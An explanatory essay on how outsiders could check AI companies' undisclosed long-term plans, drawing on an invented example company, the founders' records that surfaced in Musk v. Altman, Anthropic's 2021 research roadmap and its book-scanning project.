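# Checking an AI company's secret long-term plans without making them public

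## What a secret plan is and what outsiders could check

Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish some of their plans and keep the rest secret. Much of this secrecy is ordinary business practice, but the companies expect their technology to change nearly everyone's life, so governments, rivals, employees and the public have reasons to want to know whether the private aims match the public ones. Checking a secret plan means getting a trustworthy answer to that question while the plan stays secret. People in several fields have tried similar checks, using court orders, inspections, small committees with security clearance, sealed documents and outside readers. Very little of that experience involves AI companies' plans. Most work on verification in AI deals with models, computing power or risk reports, and its lessons apply only partly to plans.

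A secret plan is an aim or course of action that an organisation's leaders have decided on but not disclosed. In a staged plan, later steps depend on earlier ones, and the organisation may announce only the early steps. Internal records are memos, emails, minutes, roadmaps and logs that people inside the organisation made at the time. AI companies have such records. A lawsuit made some of OpenAI's public, and Anthropic had a secret roadmap in 2021.

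Ostler, an invented company, has a three-step plan. First, it will sell a coding assistant to any business that wants one, as it advertises on its website. Second, it will use the assistant to automate its own research, which the staff know and outsiders can guess. Third, once its systems are well ahead of everyone else's, it will stop selling access and keep the strongest system for itself. This third step appears only in a memo to the board, and on its website Ostler promises that it will always offer its best system to everybody.

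Ostler's methods for the second step are a trade secret, which doesn't contradict anything the company has told the public. The third step makes the website false. Many plans fall in between. For example, Ostler might also be quietly preparing to enter medicine, about which it has made no promises. A useful test is whether someone who had read the company's public statements would conclude, on learning the hidden part, that the company had misled them. Accusations of this kind are common and hard to settle. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of calling for regulation with the hidden goal of sidelining competitors. No public document could prove or refute that accusation.

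The third step is also secret in a deeper way. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes shallow government secrets, where the public knows that officials are withholding something, from deep ones, where a small group hides even the fact that it is hiding anything. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. In these terms, Ostler's research methods are a shallow secret and its third step is a deep one, because outsiders can ask to see the methods but don't know that there is a third step to ask about.

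### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Competition is the most obvious reason for secrecy. When OpenAI released figures in November 2026 on how fast its models were improving, it mentioned their "competitive sensitivity" in *People must remain in control of the future*. There is also a public-interest argument that a firm that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to invest in finding them. This reasoning justifies keeping a training recipe secret, and perhaps an unannounced product, but it does little to justify secrecy about Ostler's third step.

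Another reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. A company that explains in detail how it guards its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, helps anyone trying to steal them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, even though they want companies to disclose more.

Companies also want to be free to change course, and outsiders tend to read a published plan as a promise. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic revised its guidelines in February 2026 and split them into two columns. One lists what Anthropic rules out for itself whatever others do, and the other lists what it would like every developer to avoid but does not promise to avoid alone. In the same year, the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety,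 criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding earlier pledges to pause. The criticism looks fair, but a company that never published a pledge could not have lost marks for abandoning it.

The last argument for secrecy is that, in a race between developers, sharing science and code keeps the followers close behind the leader, which leaves the leader less room to slow down and add safety measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about technical openness in 2017. But *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, his paper, calls openness about values, goals and governance "generally welcome", since it should favour projects whose goals many people can accept, and supports letting outsiders supervise an organisation's plans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a similar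 distinction between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines).

Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to consent to a company's plans. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit all of humanity, and in 2025 it was reorganising itself on terms that outsiders could not see. In April 2025, critics comparing the old safeguards with the new marked some as "Unknown", including whether the board would keep an independent majority (The Decoder, 2025). In August, more than 100 experts, former employees and public figures asked the company seven questions, including what would happen to the caps on investors' profits, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned on the issue. The signatories accused OpenAI of "making a deal on humanity's behalf" (Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed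 Humankind*), and they objected to the undisclosed terms as much as to the deal itself.

Power is another concern. Bostrom worries that a small group could monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and notes that a government can step in at the right moment only if it can see what a project is capable of. *OpenAI insiders' call* (Axios, 2024) reports on an open letter in which more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight."

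Openness also helps to correct mistakes. Bostrom observes that developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because abilities are tested all the time, and that outsiders are less likely to share the delusion. Rival companies are outsiders too, and OpenAI complains that it makes "consequential safety decisions" without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

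The case for secrecy is therefore strong for techniques and weak for aims, but a real roadmap mixes the two. A page that gives the aim of Ostler's second step probably also gives the date by which Ostler expects its assistant to be good enough, and that date would be very useful to a competitor. Some people would publish almost everything, as *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI research. Others have asked only for a version of the plan with the sensitive parts obscured.

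### The 2022 challenge, and the possibility of no plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that request in December 2022. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the approach was a bad one and praised OpenAI for stating it anyway. Their colleague Rob Bensinger, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, passed on their request to Anthropic and DeepMind: come up with a plan, with branches if necessary, write it up, and announce it with the "sensitive parts fuzzed out". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

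They granted that some vagueness was legitimate, because a plan might reveal insights about how to build more capable systems or rest on unusual ideas that would seem less credible in a short public document. Their main argument for writing plans down was that it forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two conflict or that one has turned out false.

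Yudkowsky's guess about the two companies was unflattering. He suspected that they had no secret plan better than OpenAI's and no secret plan worse than OpenAI's, because they had no plan. Bensinger added that nobody had shown the companies a draft, so the guess could be wrong. Soares thought it likelier that various individuals had plans, or pieces of plans, on which the organisation had never agreed. A commenter on Bensinger's post at the Effective Altruism Forum expected that plenty of strategic thinking went on at both companies, but would have been less surprised to find no consensus and no clearly written document. (Someone asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment. The answer was that it did not currently have one.)

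DeepMind and Anthropic later published statements of their approach, but the suspicion persists. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies chasing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, lack a plan for managing it safely. In the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave two of nine companies a D+ for "existential safety", one a D and the other six an F. The graders worked from public material and companies' survey answers, so an F could mean that a company has no plan or that it has one the panel never saw. Anyone trying to check a company's plan therefore has to allow for the possibility that none exists.

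### Six questions

An outsider can ask six separate things about a plan.

1. Did a record of it exist by a given date? If Ostler shows a regulator a memo dated 2024, the regulator needs to know that Ostler did not write it the week before the meeting.
2. Is the record unaltered? The memo may really date from 2024 and still have lost its paragraph on the third step last month.
3. Is it the plan that the leaders really follow? One reader of OpenAI's 2022 post asked who at the company had endorsed it, and ended up assuming that only the alignment team had.
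4. Is the record complete? Ostler could hand over a genuine, untouched memo about the first two steps and leave the third in another folder.
5. Does it agree with the public statements? Ostler's full memo does not, because the website promises everybody the best system.
6. Did the organisation carry it out? The pledges to pause that four companies later weakened or dropped would have passed a check on the day of publication.

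Outsiders can ask whether a secret plan exists, what it contains and when it was written, and whether anyone means to act on it. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Outsiders can establish a document's date and wording without understanding it, but deciding whether anyone means to act on it requires a judgement about people. If a search finds no record, they still have to decide whether the organisation never made a plan or withheld the record.

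### Why a plan is harder to check than a chip or a model

An inspector can count the AI chips in a company's building, and a second inspector can count them again. A model is less tangible, but it is a file, so testers can ask the same version the same questions twice and compare the results.

A plan is an intention, and a memo is only evidence of that intention. The leaders may have written the memo to please an investor, or may disagree about what it commits them to, as Soares suspected of the companies he wrote about. Intentions also change. An assessor could read a roadmap in March and report on it accurately in May, after the company had already dropped the plan for good reasons.

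Staged plans are harder to check because their later steps usually have conditions. Anthropic has proposed a worldwide suspension of the most advanced AI development, provided that no competitor takes advantage of the pause. If the suspension never happens, an observer cannot easily tell whether Anthropic went back on its proposal or the condition was never met. A plan may also never be written down, since leaders who expect a lawyer or an inspector to read their memos have a reason to write fewer of them.

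Even written claims can be too vague to test. Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI companies' safety for the evaluation group METR, argued in September 2026 that what companies publish about the danger of losing control of AI is too high-level and imprecise to "verify" or "disprove". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she therefore wants investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone talks of auditing. She is writing about claims about risk, and statements of long-term aims are, if anything, vaguer.

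### What public evidence can settle

Checking a company's plans is easiest when the company has already made a public promise and outsiders only have to find out whether it kept it. A careful study by Wang and colleagues attempts this for the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. The commitments include testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights and reporting on capabilities. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024.

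The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments. They looked for evidence on each indicator in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. An indicator scored 1 if they found enough public documentation to show that the company had done what it described, and 0 if they did not. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest.

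The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies scored poorly on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average there as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Palantir's score would account for the difference, since it is 0% in their text and 100% in their score tables.

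A company may score low on weight security because it guards its weights badly, or because it guards them well but chooses not to say how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them. Some companies may not have had the right to disclose what they had shared with governments or other companies.

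Scores of one are not fully reliable either. Several companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated pictures and sound because they made no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

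Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about a commitment, perhaps six months after making it, in a form that others can verify. This would help with promises in general but not much with Ostler, because the company is keeping the promise on its website for now. Ostler sells its best system to everybody until the third step, so a scorer working from public documents would give it a 1. The only evidence against the company is the memo to the board.

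## OpenAI's private aims and the records that a lawsuit brought out

Outsiders can now read many of the private messages between OpenAI's founders because of a lawsuit by one of them, Elon Musk. Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He later founded a rival company, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a federal court in California, accusing them of secretly turning a charity into a business. Both sides had to disclose their files in the case, Musk v. Altman.

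### What OpenAI said in public

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Microsoft staff repeated that phrase in a slide deck the following August. OpenAI also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the founding documents, in which the founders promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", meaning to release it for anyone to use, and not to organise the company "for the private gain of any person".

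In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter in which it repeated its promise to benefit everyone, but warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with a cap on investors' returns. The founders' private records show that they turned away from openness and towards profit earlier than these public statements suggest.

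### What the founders wrote to each other

On 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, emailed Musk that as they got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange on 5 March 2024 to show that Musk had never expected it to give its most advanced technology away. The quotation in the body of that post ends in an ellipsis. In the full email, as reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes documents from lawsuits, Sutskever added that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". This part is more awkward for OpenAI because its public announcement had presented openness as a service to the world.

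The records on profit begin in 2017, when the founders realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2024) published many of them on 13 December 2024. On 13 July 2017 Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman sent Musk a staged plan. OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and making hardware from 2018, and after that a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. The public could see only the first stage. In the copy that OpenAI published, a black bar covers whatever Brockman wrote underneath.

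The plan broke down within weeks over who would be in charge. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 15 September he registered a company to house the for-profit. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote that his terms would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered that they should either leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk had received all these emails, so he could produce them without a court order. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes several that first became public through his lawsuit.

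Musk had not received Brockman's private notes. On 6 November 2017, after talking to Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". A b-corp, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. He also wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit.

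In January 2018, Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. That March, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

| Record | Written | Public by | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
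| Sutskever's email on openness | January 2016 | March 2024 | OpenAI published it |
| Brockman's three-stage path | July 2017 | December 2024 | OpenAI published it |
| Brockman's notes on the b-corp | November 2017 | January 2026 | The judge quoted them |
| Scott's question about donors | Early 2018 | January 2026 | The judge quoted it |

All four took more than seven years to reach the public. By then OpenAI had been running a for-profit business for at least five.

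### How discovery works, and what it keeps back

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Requests must be proportionate to the case, and either side may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions, and can demand documents and testimony from people who are not parties to the suit. Copyright suits against Anthropic have also brought out internal records through discovery.

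Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's notes through discovery and questioned him about particular passages. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* reports that the journal runs to hundreds of pages. The public did not know it existed until January 2026. A discovery demand usually names a subject, such as OpenAI's corporate structure, so lawyers can turn up documents they have never heard of. This makes discovery one of the few tools that work on deep secrets. Companies also have to supply a witness to speak for them. OpenAI's witness testified that, after forming the for-profit, it had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. When a company shares its plans with an investor, copies remain in the investor's files, and discovery can reach those too. Scott's email came out this way, through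 discovery from OpenAI's partner.

Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, put up more resistance. In October 2025 a magistrate judge ordered him to hand over a "self-deleting" memo, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order two weeks later. MLex (2025) reports her remark that OpenAI's board had reviewed this memo, which was about Brockman, before it dismissed Altman in November 2023. (He was back within days.)

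All this material goes to the other side's lawyers, but most of it goes no further, because a protective order usually forbids them to share it. The public has a claim to a document only once somebody files it with the court, and even then a judge may seal it. According to the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) at Stanford, the judge weighs one party's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in open records, and generally seals a document only if the party can show a "compelling" interest. The centre also points out that trials have become rare, so pretrial filings are often all the public ever gets.

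Musk v. Altman is an example of the test in use. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed its request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, with passages blacked out in the public version. In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' requests to seal, noting that many concerned information irrelevant to her rulings. She would reconsider if anyone used the same documents at trial. But her own ruling depended on Brockman's notes, so she quoted them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out in *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) that, for a few days, the notes were under seal while anyone could read the judge's extracts. Swift (2026) reported in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* that newly unsealed filings included more passages and Brockman's deposition.

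The rules changed again at the trial, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to publish every exhibit that the court admitted by three o'clock the same day. The judge told the parties to negotiate over sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents. Outsiders can also challenge a seal. In the *Anoke v. Twitter Order* (2024), a court in the same district agreed to hear a journalist's request to unseal a document, although he had no part in the dispute. He had to know that the sealed document existed to make the request.

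A lawsuit can therefore reveal a sentence about a company's intentions while its trade secrets stay hidden, which is roughly what people who want to check secret plans are looking for. But the lawyers decide what to file, and they choose what helps them win. Anything that neither side wanted to use remains in their files.

### Two readings of Brockman's notes

Musk's lawyers presented the notes as a confession. Altman and Brockman had assured Musk in September 2017 that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Six weeks later Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", and sixteen months after that OpenAI had a for-profit arm. Under California law, a promise can be fraud if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. Gonzalez Rogers found that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", and refused to dismiss the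 claim. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side resisting dismissal, so she decided only that a jury might reasonably agree with Musk.

OpenAI replied the next day with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). There, the line about a lie comes just before a note that the founders should instead say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. On this reading, Brockman was working out how to avoid lying. By OpenAI's account, Musk had asked him and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They never accepted. Elsewhere in the same entry, Sutskever calls his preferences "not set in stone", and Brockman ranks three options: a b-corp with suitable controls, a nonprofit with plenty of money, and leaving to start something else.

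OpenAI also showed that Musk's side had trimmed a quotation. According to his filing, Musk insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of the call, he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or an ordinary company. The judge repeated the trimmed version, writing in the order that Musk insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

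OpenAI chose its extracts too, and marked a cut in the middle of the November entry. Its longer version still includes Brockman's admission that "the true answer is that we want him out". The claim that nobody ever lied to Musk is persuasive about his formal terms, but less so about the friendlier messages, such as Altman's assurance to Zilis that he was happy with keeping the nonprofit and continuing to support it. The blogger thezvi is often scathing about Altman's honesty, but in *OpenAI #16* considers Altman's account of the break with Musk "the more accurate one".

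The notes are good evidence of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted, and of Brockman's discomfort about saying anything else. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan, because a well-funded nonprofit was still one of the options.

Both sides agree that OpenAI's leaders planned a for-profit well before they announced one, and this is the point that matters most to outsiders. OpenAI's defence is that all the founders, including Musk, had decided by the summer of 2017 that a for-profit came next. If that is right, then about twenty months before they announced OpenAI LP, OpenAI's leaders already expected the nonprofit stage to end, and they kept collecting donations in the meantime. By OpenAI's figures, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. In 2018, Scott raised the question of whether those donors knew. Nobody asked the jury this, because the case was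 about what Musk knew.

### Standing, deadlines and the verdict

Discovery requires a lawsuit, and a lawsuit requires a plaintiff with standing, meaning a stake that the law recognises. OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing because he had made most of his donations through donor-advised funds, where a donor can recommend grants but no longer owns the money. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. California once allowed only its attorney general to enforce the terms of a charitable gift, but since 1964 its courts have also allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", and she held that a donor like Musk qualifies.

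The 1964 ruling was meant to protect charities from harassment by preventing the general public from suing. An ordinary ChatGPT user could not have brought this case, however badly misled. Musk could because he was a founder and one of the largest donors, and he could afford it because he is the richest man in the world. He also ran a competitor. Ostler was never a charity and has no donors. Its customers would probably have no claim until the third step had harmed them.

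Musk also had to sue in time. California allows three years to sue for fraud, counted from when the victim discovered it or should have, so his claim was too late if that happened before August 2021. Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have seen how far it had gone before 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk had also testified that he began to suspect he was being "swindled" in 2017. OpenAI's best defence against the charge of a secret plan was therefore that Musk had known about the plan.

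This deadline is especially awkward when a company carries out its plan in stages, because a plaintiff can show little harm after the first stage and may be too late to sue after the last.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The deadlines for suing fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

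The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. It also didn't decide which reading of the notes was correct. By the time of the trial, Musk was suing OpenAI for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (Good Morning America, 2026). He was no longer pursuing fraud, the claim that depended most directly on what Brockman intended.

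Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). xAI was also pursuing an appeal that summer, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

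### Requests and leaks

People without a lawsuit can ask OpenAI for its records. In its tax filings up to 2021, it said any member of the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and rules on conflicts of interest. When the magazine WIRED asked for them in late 2023, the company said its policy had changed and supplied only a limited financial statement. In 2025, critics of its restructuring wrote letters asking for, among other things, the for-profit company's operating agreement, the contract that sets out its purpose and its duties to the mission. Such letters do not oblige the company to answer, or to swear that its answers are true.

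Leaks are faster than lawsuits and can concern plans a company has not yet carried out. In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Altman had described three "endgames" for OpenAI to its staff. ThePrint reports that he had also publicly set three goals that year, which were to build an automated AI researcher, speed up science and economic growth, and give everyone on earth a personal AGI. The public goals can be read in Altman's published words, while the report of the endgames is a journalist's account of what staff heard. Staff who talk also take a risk, since OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information.

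Journalists have also reported that, while OpenAI was promising to benefit humanity as a whole, people there discussed having countries bid against each other for its technology. Such an auction would be very hard to reconcile with that promise, but a report that somebody proposed it does not establish that the leaders adopted it. A court could have demanded the emails about it and questioned the participants under oath, whereas a newspaper reader has to judge the reporters and their sources.

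### The case against the six questions

Discovery gives good evidence of when documents were written. Each email sat in several people's inboxes, so a forger would have had to change all the copies. Even so, Gonzalez Rogers dates Altman's "enthusiastic" reply to the day after Musk's ultimatum, while the copy that OpenAI published dates it to the same minute as the ultimatum, 2:17 p.m. on 20 September. OpenAI's copy also has a capital "I" where the court's has a small one. The difference is unimportant, but it is a reminder that the public often sees a transcription. Brockman wrote his notes alone and sent them to no one. The evidence for their date is his own testimony and that OpenAI, which had every reason to challenge the date, reprinted the entries under it.

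Tampering is risky for much the same reason. Once the opponent's lawyers have a full copy, they benefit from exposing any change, and a judge can punish it. This protects the court better than it protects the public, who relied on Musk's lawyers and then on OpenAI to show them the text around each quoted line.

No verdict settled whether the notes recorded the plan that OpenAI's leaders were actually following. But Musk's lawyers could make Brockman explain the notes under oath, which hardly any other way of checking a plan allows. It is harder to check whether the record is complete. OpenAI's redactions, the sealed filings and the unpublished pages of the journal may hide nothing of interest, or they may hide the rest of the plan for a "Government project".

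The records are most useful for comparing OpenAI's private aims with its public statements, which anyone can now do. On openness, a gap between the two opened in January 2016, and the Charter partly closed it in April 2018. On profit, the gap lasted from July 2017 until March 2019. People hardly needed a lawsuit to see whether the founders carried out their plan, because the for-profit opened publicly in 2019, a year later than Brockman had proposed.

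The delay limits what a court can do about plans still under way. The other weakness is that leaders learn from cases like this one to put less in writing. Altman was already careful about this in December 2018, when he offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email" and suggested a meeting. He may have been worried about hackers or competitors. Whatever his reason, keeping details out of email leaves less for a court to find later. Companies must preserve relevant documents once they expect a lawsuit, but that duty does not require anyone to keep a journal, and executives who followed the trial have good reason not to keep one like Brockman's.

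## Anthropic's secret roadmap of 2021 and its published roadmap of 2026

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. In July of that year Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, wrote a research roadmap for his colleagues, which outsiders first read in October 2026 after a copyright lawsuit made it public. By then Anthropic was also voluntarily publishing a roadmap with a date for each goal, so outsiders can check the company's actions against both plans.

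### Kaplan's roadmap

Kaplan called his document *Concise Research Roadmap*. *5 年前的机密文档被泄露*, a report on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, describes it as a confidential internal document of three or four pages. When he wrote it, Anthropic was about half a year old, had raised $124 million and had nothing to sell. Leiphone gives the contents in Chinese, so English translations may differ from Kaplan's own words.

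The plan was based on the idea that Anthropic could reach AGI by building large models with a long memory and then improving them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results so that it produces more of them. People would supply some of the rewards and automatic checks would supply the rest.

The first product of this method would be a conversational software engineer that could write functions, find bugs and discuss coding style, and would eventually be as good as a human colleague. To get there, models had to learn to use tools, for example to search for information or to find a fault by making a program print out what it is doing. Kaplan, first author on the research into scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, wanted to prepare for models with a trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The roadmap also covered the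 security of model weights, the study of what goes on inside a model, and outside evaluation by academics and governments.

Kaplan's colleagues commented in the margins. They disagreed about whether to build the best coding assistant or demonstrate what a model could do with tools, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decided to do the demonstrations first and build the best assistant in the long run. Tom Brown, another co-founder, thought that letting a model browse a store of code would be an easy and valuable start. Amanda Askell, who worked on alignment, warned that safety and capabilities research would drift apart if one dealt only with ordinary language and the other with code. Sam McCandlish asked how Anthropic could safely release tools that run outside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a program can do no damage.

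In the comments, the chief executive chooses between two priorities, so the roadmap is more than one man's draft. When Yudkowsky guessed in December 2022 that Anthropic had no plan, the company had a research plan that was 17 months old. But Yudkowsky was asking how Anthropic meant to get through the arrival of AGI safely, and Leiphone reports nothing in the roadmap about what the company would do if its systems became too dangerous to continue.

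### How far Anthropic followed it

Leiphone concludes that Anthropic delivered on every branch of the roadmap. Anthropic's public statements in 2021 were much shorter. The *‘Anthropic’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists that year's funding announcement under the headline "Anthropic Raises $124 Million to Build More Reliable, General AI Systems". In its launch message, Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company" and invited applicants to help it "combine safety research with scaling ML models".

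| Roadmap, July 2021 | Launch message and funding headline, 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Models of a trillion parameters or more | "Scaling", with no size given | Anthropic treats its models' size as confidential |
| A conversational software engineer | No mention | Claude Code, February 2025 |
| Learning to use tools | No mention | Claude can operate a computer and connect to outside software |
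| Long memory | No mention | Claude could take in 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) by May 2023, and later a million |
| Automatic rewards as well as human ones | No mention | Constitutional AI, December 2022, in which one model judges another's answers against written principles |
| Safety research in step with capabilities | Yes | Disputed |

The public and private accounts agree on the general direction. Readers of the launch message knew that Anthropic would build large models and do safety research on them, but they could not have known that it wanted to build an artificial colleague for programmers. Neither statement mentions any product. That plan looks like an ordinary trade secret, since Anthropic had not told anyone that it would stay out of software.

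The AI engineer is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders followed the plan, because it was a specific goal and Anthropic achieved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code. The order of events fits the plan less well, since Kaplan's first test case arrived three and a half years after the plan and Anthropic says two years of ordinary chatbots came before the coding agents.

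Long memory and bigger models are weaker evidence, because nearly every AI company pursued them. Even the coding assistant was a familiar idea, since GitHub had released Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type, a month before Kaplan wrote. Some of the online readers quoted by Leiphone said that plenty of researchers had such ideas and that the achievement was carrying them out. There is also selection bias, because people are reading this roadmap as a result of Anthropic's success, and nobody is looking through the 2021 plans of companies that failed, some of which probably had the same goals. A fairer test would be to list every goal in the document before looking at what happened, then count both the hits and the misses.

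The other difficulty is that only one document came out. Leiphone's account of the plans for training data covers text, code, proposed changes to code and records of debugging. A month before Kaplan wrote, Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from LibGen, a pirate library, according to a court finding that Sony Music Publishing (2026) cites in its own suit against the company. Leiphone's account does not mention this, though the roadmap may have. Anthropic also had other documents about its plans. MLex's *Authors seek Anthropic's sales pitches to investors in US copyright case* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a group of authors asked for an order making the company hand over what it had given investors in 2021 and 2022. They argued that the pitches might "bear on the veracity of representations" that Anthropic had made in court. A start-up is likely to describe its commercial aims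 more fully to investors than to its researchers.

### Project Panama

The same group of authors exposed Anthropic's Project Panama. Company documents quoted in RTTNews' *Anthropic's AI Training Method Under Scrutiny* (2026) describe it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". The planning material included the line, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

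Anthropic wanted Claude to learn to write well, and thought books would teach it better than the internet. It put Tom Turvey, a former Google manager who had helped create Google Books, in charge of the effort, according to Antena 3's *Compania Anthropic este acuzată că ar fi distrus milioane de cărţi*. The company bought used books tens of thousands at a time from dealers such as Better World Books. A contractor cut off the spines with a hydraulic machine and scanned the loose pages, and a recycling firm took the remains. According to Adevărul's *Gigantul Anthropic, acuzat că a cumpărat, distrus și scanat în secret cărți*, one supplier said Anthropic was looking for a contractor that could process between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

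The project became widely known only after the court unsealed thousands of pages from the authors' lawsuit. According to Antena 3, The Washington Post was the first to report on the planning document, in January 2026. Adevărul dates the document's release to the end of July, but January fits the Post's report better.

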